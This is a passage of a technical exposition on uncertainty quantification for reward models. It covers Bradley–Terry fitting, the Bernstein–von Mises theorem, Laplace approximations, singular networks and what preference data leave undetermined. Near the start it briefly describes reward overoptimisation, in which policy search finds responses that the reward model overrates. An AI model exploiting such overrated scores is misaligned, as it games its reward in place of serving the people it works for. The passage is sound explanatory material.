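# Uncertainty quantification for singular and non-identifiable models such as reward models

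## Reward models, Gaussian posteriors and when the approximation is valid

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single numerical score to a response to a prompt, meant to track how much people would like that response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use the score in place of human judgement to train or steer a language model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off a score might be and reporting this as an error bar, an interval or a full probability distribution.

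The error bars matter because whoever uses the score also searches for responses that score well, and this search finds responses that the network overrates as well as good ones. If the search goes far enough, predicted reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Error bars that widened on the overrated responses would let a developer discount them.

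The usual way to get error bars is to place a Gaussian around the network's fitted weights. A classical theorem justifies this for regular models, but deep reward models are not regular, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### From comparisons to scores

Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is the assumption that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

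$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ turns the first form into the second. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so comparisons leave some parts of the reward undetermined, including its overall level.

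Training fits the network to the choices that people made. If $y_w$ is the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the network gave the winning response a 70% chance, the loss is 0.36; if the other response had won, the loss would have been 1.20. Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Human choices may well depart from the formula, which would also affect the error bars.

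The network is normally a language model with a small linear "head" in place of its output layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the score as $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the language model's feature vector and $\eta$ holds the weights of the head. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, $\phi$ has 4,096 entries. If $\phi$ were fixed, fitting the reward model would be an ordinary logistic regression with 4,096 coefficients, but developers train the features and the head together. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, takes the score at the last token of the response and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

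According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with the survey), most developers train reward models for a single pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting. In its experiments on open-ended chat, where no fixed rule can check an answer, *RRC* (2026) also makes one pass, through 40,500 labelled comparisons in batches of 256, or about 160 weight updates. The Gaussian methods below all start from a peak of the likelihood, which a network may not have reached after so few updates.

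What do developers then do with the scores? The simplest use is best-of-N sampling: draw N responses from the language model, score them all and return the top one. The other main use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Writing $\pi$ for the model under training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model it started from, the usual aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

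where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved from the old one and $\tau$ sets the price of moving.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, who judged pairs of explanations attached to texts. It fitted five small networks with the Bradley–Terry loss, froze them, and used their average score as the reward. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote eight candidate explanations for each text, and the networks scored each one. For AI-written texts, the study also examined pairs in which one explanation pointed towards AI authorship and the other towards a human author. People chose the one that correctly pointed towards AI 50.8% of the time. A reward model could therefore predict these people's preferences perfectly, with small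 and justified error bars, and still be almost useless for telling which explanation was right. Error bars on a preference reward measure uncertainty about the preference, which is also the target in the rest of the theory.

### Posterior, epistemic uncertainty and Fisher information

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of the model and $\mathcal D$ for the data. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior $\pi(\theta)$, a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to obtain the posterior:

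$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta).$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate maximises the likelihood, and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate maximises the posterior. They differ only because the posterior includes the prior.

The spread of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) point out in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that this uncertainty shrinks on average as data accumulate, whereas noise in the labels by definition does not. If people split evenly between two responses, an analyst with a million comparisons can tell that the reward difference is very close to zero, but still can't predict the next person's choice better than chance.

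How much a dataset can narrow the posterior depends on the Fisher information,

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(X\mid\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\log p(X\mid\theta)^\top\big],$$

a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves in each direction of parameter space. High curvature means that a small change in the parameters makes the data noticeably less probable. For the linear head, Liu and colleagues give the contribution of one comparison as

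$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two feature vectors. The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 for an even contest and drops to about 0.01 when one response wins 99% of the time, so lopsided comparisons teach very little. The matrix $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ has rank one. A single comparison therefore informs the analyst about one direction only, and a direction along which no compared pair ever differs receives no information at all. With 4,096 features, it takes at least 4,096 comparisons with linearly independent feature differences before the sum has an inverse.

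### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Dennis Lindley's generation of Bayesians inherited the result from much earlier work.

 Laplace had the idea two centuries ago, Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises gave it explicit form in the early twentieth century, and Joseph Doob supplied the first rigorous proof in 1949, according to the short history that Dehaene (2019), in *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, provides. A modern version appears in Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*. Take $n$ independent observations from a model with parameter $\theta_0$, and let $\hat\theta_n$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate. Then, as $n$ grows,

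$$\Big\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_n)-\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_n,\;\tfrac1n I(\theta_0)^{-1}\big)\Big\|_{TV}\to 0 .$$

The double bars denote total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The conditions are these:

1. A single true value $\theta_0$ generated the data, and it lies in the interior of the parameter space, whose dimension stays fixed as $n$ grows.
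2. The likelihood is smooth enough near $\theta_0$ to have a quadratic expansion.
3. The Fisher information at $\theta_0$ is invertible.
4. With enough data, statistical tests can tell $\theta_0$ apart from all parameters more than any given distance away. Together with the condition on the prior, this makes the posterior consistent: it piles up around $\theta_0$.
5. The prior density is continuous and positive at $\theta_0$.

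The expansion in the second condition does most of the work. Move away from the truth by a small step $h/\sqrt n$, and the log-likelihood changes by approximately

$$h^\top Z_n-\tfrac12\,h^\top I(\theta_0)\,h,$$

where $Z_n$ is a random vector that depends on the data. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian curve, provided that the quadratic bends downwards in every direction, which is what the third condition guarantees. Over distances of order $1/\sqrt n$ a continuous prior is practically constant and cancels out. Consistency takes care of everything further away.

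When the theorem applies, the posterior's width shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times the data halves the error bar. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the usual expectation that more data tighten the posterior to this result. The prior's influence vanishes in the limit, so analysts who start with different priors reach the same answer. Also in the limit, a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, has correct coverage, meaning that about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. Castillo adds that no valid interval can be shorter in the limit. Dehaene notes that if the model is wrong, the posterior can still become Gaussian and concentrate around the closest available parameter, but its intervals are no longer guaranteed to have correct coverage.

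### The Laplace approximation

The theorem describes a limit and refers to a true parameter that nobody knows. The Laplace approximation is the version that an analyst can compute from one dataset:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}},\,H^{-1}\big),\qquad H=-\nabla_\theta^2\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\Big|_{\theta=\hat\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}}.$$

The Laplace approximation comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of the log-posterior at its peak, where the first derivative is zero and only the curvature $H$ remains. In a regular model, as the sample size $n$ grows, $H/n$ approaches the Fisher information $I(\theta_0)$, and the gap between the MAP and maximum-likelihood estimates becomes negligible compared with the posterior's width. The Laplace Gaussian therefore approaches the Gaussian in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, and in this sense the theorem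 justifies the approximation.

The posterior becomes Gaussian only in the limit, so the rate of convergence matters for a finite dataset. With the number of parameters $p$ held fixed, the total variation error typically falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Dehaene's bound on the Kullback–Leibler error, which applies to log-concave posteriors, grows as $p^3$. This upper bound does not give the actual error for any particular network, but it shows why $n$ has to be large relative to $p$. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, in *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?*, point out that a small total variation distance does not in general ensure that the means and variances agree, and those are the numbers people report. They derive error bounds that an analyst can compute without knowing the true parameter, but the bounds still assume a unique maximum-likelihood estimate.

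A Gaussian prior adds positive curvature in every direction, so $H$ usually has an inverse, and the software returns a covariance matrix, even when the data add none in some directions. Whether that matrix describes the posterior depends on the conditions above, which the calculation does not check.

### A regular case with 1,000 comparisons

In the simplest example, 1,000 people independently compare two fixed responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to one prompt $x$, and 700 prefer $y_1$. The only parameter is the reward difference $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$.

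The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value at which the predicted probability equals the observed share:

$$\hat d=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.847.$$

Each comparison contributes Fisher information $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, so a thousand contribute 210. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{210}=0.069$, and the 95% interval is $0.847\pm1.96\times0.069$, or about 0.71 to 0.98. The logistic function converts these endpoints to preference rates of 67% and 73%.

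The exact posterior can be computed here. With a flat prior on $d$, it has mean 0.848 and standard deviation 0.069, so the Gaussian approximation is correct for all practical purposes. With ten comparisons and seven wins, the approximation is visibly worse. The Gaussian has centre 0.85 and standard deviation 0.69, while the exact posterior has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.74 because it is skewed to the right.

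The prior also has less influence as the number of comparisons grows. Replacing the flat prior with a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation 1 moves the posterior's peak from 0.85 to 0.58 with ten comparisons, but only from 0.847 to 0.843 with a thousand.

Every condition of the theorem holds in this example, including independence, which real preference data often lack. Lambert describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF system from OpenAI, asked people to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 highly correlated pairs from the same prompt, and treating them as independent observations in the formula would give an interval that was too narrow. The bigger departure from the example is that a working reward model has to score new responses to new prompts. A separate parameter for every pair of responses would not help with that,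 so the model needs shared weights, which are the source of the failure of regularity.

### Regular, non-identifiable and singular models

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data, and non-identifiable otherwise. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, follow Sumio Watanabe in calling a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which for this type of matrix is the same as being invertible. A model that is not regular is singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) requires positive definiteness at every parameter value, whereas *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines regularity one point at a time and does not require identifiability. The theorem relies on identifiability and an invertible Fisher information matrix at the true parameter.

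The two requirements can fail separately, as the thousand comparisons show if one writes the reward difference in a less convenient way. First put $d=w^2$ and treat $w$ as the parameter. The values $w=0.92$ and $w=-0.92$ now fit the data equally well, and no test will ever separate them. This breaks the uniqueness of the true value and, with it, consistency. The Fisher information at either value is perfectly healthy. The posterior has two narrow peaks, and under a symmetric prior a Gaussian on one of them misses half the probability however many comparisons come in. (The damage is confined to $w$: both peaks give the same $d$.)

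If $d=w^3$ and the true difference is zero, the model is identifiable because each $w$ gives a different $d$. But the slope of $w^3$ is zero at $w=0$, so the Fisher information vanishes there, which breaks the third condition. Without the quadratic term that would make the posterior Gaussian, the log-likelihood falls off as $w^6$. The posterior's width therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as much data.

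Neural networks can violate both requirements at once. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) compares a logistic regression, $\sigma(\alpha+\beta x)$, with a minimal neural network, $\gamma+\delta\,\sigma(\alpha+\beta x)$. The logistic regression satisfies both requirements as long as the input varies. In the network, setting $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=0$ gives the constant function $\tfrac12$ for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a plane of parameter values yields the same predictions. The information matrix is also singular whenever $\beta=0$, because the output then responds to changes in $\gamma$ and $\delta$ in fixed proportion. Directions along which the likelihood does not change, such as those within the plane, are called flat directions. Large networks have many redundant weights that create them.

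The redundancy appears to be tied to what makes networks useful, so a tidier design would not remove it without loss. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that, for regression with unlimited data, the best-fitting network always captures some of the relationship between input and output if there is one. They also prove that, for smooth models that meet the paper's identifiability conditions, there are some relationships that the best fit misses entirely.

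Murfet and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation does not apply to neural networks, since its derivation needs a regular model. People still use it. For example, Schmitt and colleagues placed the Bernstein–von Mises Gaussian over all the weights of a reinforcement-learning agent and let the agent explore where its value estimates were most uncertain. They concede that not all of the theorem's assumptions can hold in that setting, but the agent matched an established ensemble method on a hard exploration benchmark. This is fair evidence that the Gaussian can help direct an agent towards unfamiliar situations. The result does not show whether the Gaussian has good coverage, because an agent can explore well even if its error bars are all too small by the same factor.

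One remedy is to treat the features as given and use the Gaussian only for the linear head, which reduces the problem to logistic regression. This helps, but the error bar then omits uncertainty about the features. The theorem assumes a model fixed in advance, whereas here the features are learned from the same data as the head. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* identifies this problem in a similar design, a network with Bayesian treatment of its output layer only.

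Another approach is to change the parameters. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) gives an example from models of systems that evolve over time. In the standard parameterisation, many parameter values describe the same system, so the posterior cannot satisfy a Bernstein–von Mises theorem. A canonical form removes this redundancy, and the posterior then satisfies the theorem, although the data and the system are unchanged. The theorem's failure for a network's weights therefore does not by itself rule out a sound interval for something the weights determine, such as the reward difference between two responses. Nobody has a comparably simple canonical form for deep networks, so such an interval has to be justified for the particular quantity of interest.

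### True values on the boundary

The posterior can fail to approach a Gaussian when the true parameter lies on the boundary of the parameter space, even if the information matrix is invertible in the interior. Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Nonregular Models*, studied this problem in medical imaging, where the concentration of a tracer cannot be negative and is often exactly zero. They prove that some components of the posterior then follow a Gamma distribution, which is skewed and covers only positive numbers, and that these components shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) extends the analysis to priors that exclude the true parameter, and shows that the limiting shape depends on the geometry of the boundary.

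A preference probability lies on the boundary of its range when everyone prefers the same response. Suppose the true probability is 1 and all of a thousand people choose the first response. Under a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at 1 and falls away on one side only, with 95% of its mass above 0.997. Doubling the data halves the posterior's width, whereas in a regular model it would shrink the width by a factor of only about 1.4. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite reward difference. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the difference grows, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate, and a Laplace approximation has no mode to centre on unless the prior creates one. A pair with a single label is always unanimous in the data, even if people in general would disagree about it. Taken alone, each such pair would push its reward difference to infinity. The fitted scores stay finite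 because of the prior, the weights shared with other pairs, and the decision to stop training after one pass.

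## Deciding which reward quantities preference data can determine

Preference data can determine the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, provided that comparisons link the two and the analyst assumes a noise level. However many comparisons people make, the data can't determine the individual score that a reward model outputs for each response. The analyst therefore has to decide which quantity an error bar describes before choosing how to compute it.

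### Shift and scale

Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt and add it to the reward, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+f(x)-r(x,y_2)-f(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 constants undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measurement device.

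The constants don't affect reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves this for the usual objective with its Kullback–Leibler penalty. The best policy, meaning the best distribution over responses, is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\tau}},$$

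and adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\tau}$.

The scale of the reward is also a matter of convention. Suppose that people choose with noise level $\nu$, so that the first response wins with probability $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/\nu\big)$. Doubling both the rewards and $\nu$ leaves this probability unchanged. The standard formula sets $\nu=1$, which measures reward in units of noise. In the earlier example, where 700 of 1,000 people preferred one response, this gave a reward difference of 0.847. The same votes give 1.69 with $\nu=2$, and 147 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where $\nu=400/\ln 10\approx174$. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a person's reward as a weighted combination of several component rewards, and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The data can determine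 the noise level only because this constraint fixes the units.

A one-unit gap in one reward model therefore need not mean the same as a one-unit gap in another. If two groups of people have identical values but one reads more carefully, that group's choices will be more consistent, and the model trained on them will have larger gaps.

### Responses that no chain of comparisons links

Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, all answers to one prompt, and never compare across the two pairs. Adding the same amount to the scores of A and B leaves every comparison's probability unchanged, so the data don't determine the difference between the scores of A and C. Statisticians describe this with a graph that has a point for each response and a line for each compared pair. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the graph is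 connected, one constraint, such as making the scores sum to zero, identifies all the scores. If the graph has several separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. The prompt constants are an example, because people normally compare responses only to the same prompt, which leaves different prompts in separate pieces.

Leaderboards have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits a separate set of Elo ratings for each judge and each set of contestants, with one reference rating fixed at zero in each fit. It cautions that ratings from different fits cannot be subtracted directly.

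A neural network outputs a difference between A and C whether or not the data support it, because all its scores come from shared weights. In the simplest case, a linear head on fixed features, comparisons inform only the directions along which compared pairs differ. The data therefore determine the gap between A and C if their feature difference is a linear combination of the feature differences among compared pairs. Otherwise the gap depends partly on the prior, the initial weights or the training procedure. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, cancels out of every feature difference, so comparisons never determine its coefficient.

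A connected graph doesn't guarantee finite estimates. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. This condition fails when a response wins all its comparisons, as with the unanimous vote earlier. Collecting more votes on the same pairs usually fixes this, because someone eventually votes the other way, but it can't connect a disconnected graph.

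### Two responses and unlimited comparisons

A small Bayesian example shows what happens to the error bars. Give the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two responses independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let people compare the responses as often as the analyst likes. Define the difference and the average,

$$d=r_1-r_2,\qquad m=\tfrac12(r_1+r_2),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad r_1=m+\tfrac d2,\quad r_2=m-\tfrac d2 .$$

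Under the prior, $d$ has variance 2, $m$ has variance 0.5, and the two are independent. The probability of each vote depends on $d$ alone. The votes therefore update $d$ and leave $m$ exactly as the prior had it, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1\mid\mathcal D)=0.5+\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}(d\mid\mathcal D).$$

The variance of $r_1$ starts at 1. After ten comparisons with seven wins it is about 0.6, and after a thousand with 700 wins it is 0.501. As the number of comparisons grows, the variance of the difference between the two rewards approaches 0, but the variance of each reward approaches 0.5. In this limit, the width of the error bar on a single reward depends only on the analyst's prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the variance of each reward would approach 50.

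In this example, the two rewards become perfectly correlated in the limit because only their shared level remains uncertain. If an analyst looked only at the separate error bars, assumed the errors were independent and added the variances, they would report a variance of 1 for a difference that the data determine exactly.

Coverage also fails, because the limiting 95% interval for $r_1$, $d/2\pm1.39$, contains the true value only if the true average $m$ lies between −1.39 and 1.39. Since $m$ is the same in every repetition of the experiment, the interval either always contains the true value or never does. It has 95% coverage only on average over responses whose rewards follow the prior.

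### The general result for partially identified models

Statisticians call a model partially identified when the data determine some features of its parameters and leave others open. Write $\psi$ for the part that the likelihood depends on and $\omega$ for the rest. As *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes, the prior splits into a prior on $\psi$ and a conditional prior on $\omega$ given $\psi$. Only the prior on $\psi$ changes when data arrive:

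$$p(\psi,\omega\mid\mathcal D)=p(\psi\mid\mathcal D)\,p(\omega\mid\psi).$$

With enough data and under the usual conditions, $p(\psi\mid\mathcal D)$ becomes a narrow Gaussian around the true value, while $p(\omega\mid\psi)$ does not change. The posterior therefore converges to the prior restricted to the set of parameters that have the same likelihood as the true ones. In the two-response example, this set is the line $r_1-r_2=d$, and the prior along the line is normal with variance 0.5 for each reward.

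Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, traces the idea to Dale Poirier's 1998 work and credits Moon and Schorfheide with a rigorous proof in 2012. Jiang extends the result to models without such a clean split. In one example, people report only the whole-number part of a quantity. Even unlimited reports can only narrow its mean to an interval of length one, and the prior determines how the posterior mass is distributed within that interval.

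This behavior appears in experiments on causal inference, where data often determine only a range for a causal effect. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) trained a network to predict posteriors for systems with two yes-or-no variables. Increasing the sample from 10 to 400 observations reduced the average interval width only from 0.70 to 0.63. In a regular model, the width would have shrunk to roughly a sixth of its starting value.

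An analyst who doesn't want the prior in the final answer can infer the set of parameters compatible with the data. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, put the prior on the choice probabilities, which the data do determine, and compute the set of compatible parameters for each posterior draw. They prove that, under their conditions, this distribution over sets concentrates on the true set. For the two responses, the answer would be a line with a known offset, and it would not specify where on the line the rewards lie.

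### Comparing sequences of actions

Reward learning began with agents that act over many steps. For these agents, what preference data leaves undetermined about the reward depends on what people compare. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out this dependence for finite environments and unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives reward $R(s,a,s')$. A trajectory is an endless sequence of such transitions from a starting state, a fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

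One of the changes that can escape detection is potential shaping, which replaces the reward with

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in succession until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and no comparison changes. The theorems give the following picture, in which "noisy" means that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns.

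| What people compare | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Rewards for impossible transitions only |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Rewards for unreachable transitions; shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states |
| Fragments, without noise | Rewards for impossible transitions; scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
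| Whole trajectories, without noise | At least unreachable transitions, the same shaping, and scale |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without noise | Exactly unreachable transitions, the same shaping, and scale |

Comparisons between fragments determine the most about the reward because the fragments can be of any length. People can even compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and this fixes the level of the reward. Raters of language models compare only complete responses to the same prompt, so the undetermined shift can differ for every starting state, and the ambiguity is larger than in the table's second row.

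Noisy choices reveal more about rewards than perfectly consistent ones. A perfectly consistent judge's choices reveal only the order of the options, because the judge always picks the better one, whether it is better by one unit or by two. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge picks the better option more often when its reward lead is larger, so the choice frequencies reveal the sizes of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

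The sizes of reward differences matter when outcomes are uncertain. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some positive amount. A judge without noise ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but gambling is a mistake if the prize is 9 and correct if it is 11. If the judge is noisy, the size of the prize can in principle be estimated from how often the judge prefers safety to winning. In practice, a judge with noise level 1 would prefer safety to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000, so distinguishing the two would take a great many comparisons. A finite dataset can therefore leave a quantity that unlimited data would identify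 almost as uncertain as an unidentified one.

Data that determine expected rewards in one environment may not determine them in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 3 and −1, so data that reveal only expected rewards cannot distinguish them. If the environment changes so that A happens 90% of the time, the first pair still averages 1 but the second averages 2.6. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. When data leave this kind of trade-off open, one can choose any expected rewards for the state–action pairs whose dynamics have changed and find a reward function that produces them and is compatible with the original data. The theorem covers data derived from the expected value of actions, such as expert demonstrations, and it relies on rewards that depend on the resulting state. It does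 not apply to noisy comparisons of observed fragments, because people see which outcome occurred. These comparisons still do not constrain the reward for a transition that was impossible in the original environment but is possible in the new one.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An undetermined quantity matters only if somebody uses it. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a precise test. Let $F(R)$ be the data that reward function $R$ would generate in unlimited quantity, and let $G(R)$ be the answer that the application needs. The ambiguity is harmless if

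$$F(R_1)=F(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;G(R_1)=G(R_2)$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. In words, every reward that fits the data has to lead to the same downstream answer. Applying the test to the common uses of a reward model gives this:

| Use | Adding a constant per prompt | Multiplying all rewards by $c>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | No effect | No effect |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty $\tau$ | No effect on the best policy | Same effect as dividing $\tau$ by $c$ |
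| Accepting any response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass | Changes which responses pass |
| Comparing two models' average reward on the same prompts | No effect on the gap | Multiplies the gap by $c$ |
| Comparing average rewards on different prompts | Changes the gap | Multiplies the gap by $c$ |

A developer who only picks the best of several responses can ignore both ambiguities. But comparisons alone don't determine what a score of zero means, so a company that blocks every response scoring below zero needs other information to justify that cutoff.

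When tasks vary in length, preference data may not determine the best policy. Knox and colleagues study the common assumption that people compare two equally long segments of behaviour by their partial return, the sum of rewards along each. Under this assumption, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums equally and leaves all preferences unchanged. But if the agent can finish early, the constant may change what it should do. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to head for the exit. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then never to leave. In the group's maze experiments, learning under this assumption failed catastrophically without a workaround. (Skalse's theorem on fragments avoids the problem because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths.) Similarly, if a reward model scores every turn of a conversation,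 an undetermined constant per turn could favour long conversations or short ones.

Under the partial return model, preferences between single-step segments also cannot determine the discount factor, because there are no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret instead, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best available one. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind would determine the set of optimal policies, even without noise. The regret model assumes that people can recognise an optimal decision, which is less plausible in fields they know little about.

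### Reward, attention and defaults

So far the target has been whatever reward explains people's choices. Often a developer wants something more: the judgement that people would reach if they noticed everything relevant. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing response $i$ over response $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j),$$

where $R$ is this considered reward, $\beta_{ij}\ge0$ measures how much attention the comparison receives, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer shown first. The paper proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three. Pick any rewards and any levels of attention, and defaults exist that reproduce the data exactly.

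For instance, if 55% of people choose response 1, the log-odds are 0.2. This is consistent with response 1 being better by 0.2 with full attention ($\beta=1$), or by 4 with attention of 0.05. It is even consistent with response 1 being worse by 1, if attention is 0.5 and a default of 0.7 favours it. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A subtly wrong answer makes a comparison hard for the second reason, and a Bradley–Terry fit would give a small gap with a small error bar.

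If every pair has its own free default, this non-identifiability is almost automatic, because the model has more unknowns than observations. The proposition is more informative when it sets all defaults to zero. Even then, any rewards that are higher for the majority's choice in every pair fit the data equally well, given suitable attention levels, so the data don't determine the sizes of the reward gaps.

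Preference data can partly test whether a single reward explains the choices, because the log-odds must then sum to zero around any cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Xing found nonzero sums beyond what sampling noise would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two AI models. Uneven attention can create such sums, and it can also mislead the fit. In one constructed example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority prefers the better response in every pair. The log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, with $\varepsilon$ small. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about $2.7\varepsilon$ and B about $3.3\varepsilon$ relative to C, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

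Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a consistent bias also passes. If people favour a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, the log-odds still sum to zero around each cycle, and the format bonus becomes part of the fitted reward. More votes of the same kind would only narrow the error bar around the wrong number. Separating attention from reward requires other evidence. Response times and eye movements could supply some, as Xing illustrates with data from a perceptual task.

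### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest way to remove the free constants is to report differences. An analyst can put the error bar on $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, on the preference probability it implies, or on each candidate's margin over a fixed reference response to the same prompt. This requires comparisons that link the responses, directly or through shared features, and the difference is still in units of the assumed noise. The error bar must be computed from the joint posterior, because storing only one variance per response loses the correlation between their rewards.

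Centring the scores helps when later steps need a single number for each response. The survey by Fang and colleagues notes that making the scores sum to zero gives lower variance than other linear constraints, such as setting one chosen item to zero. For reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty to the training loss,

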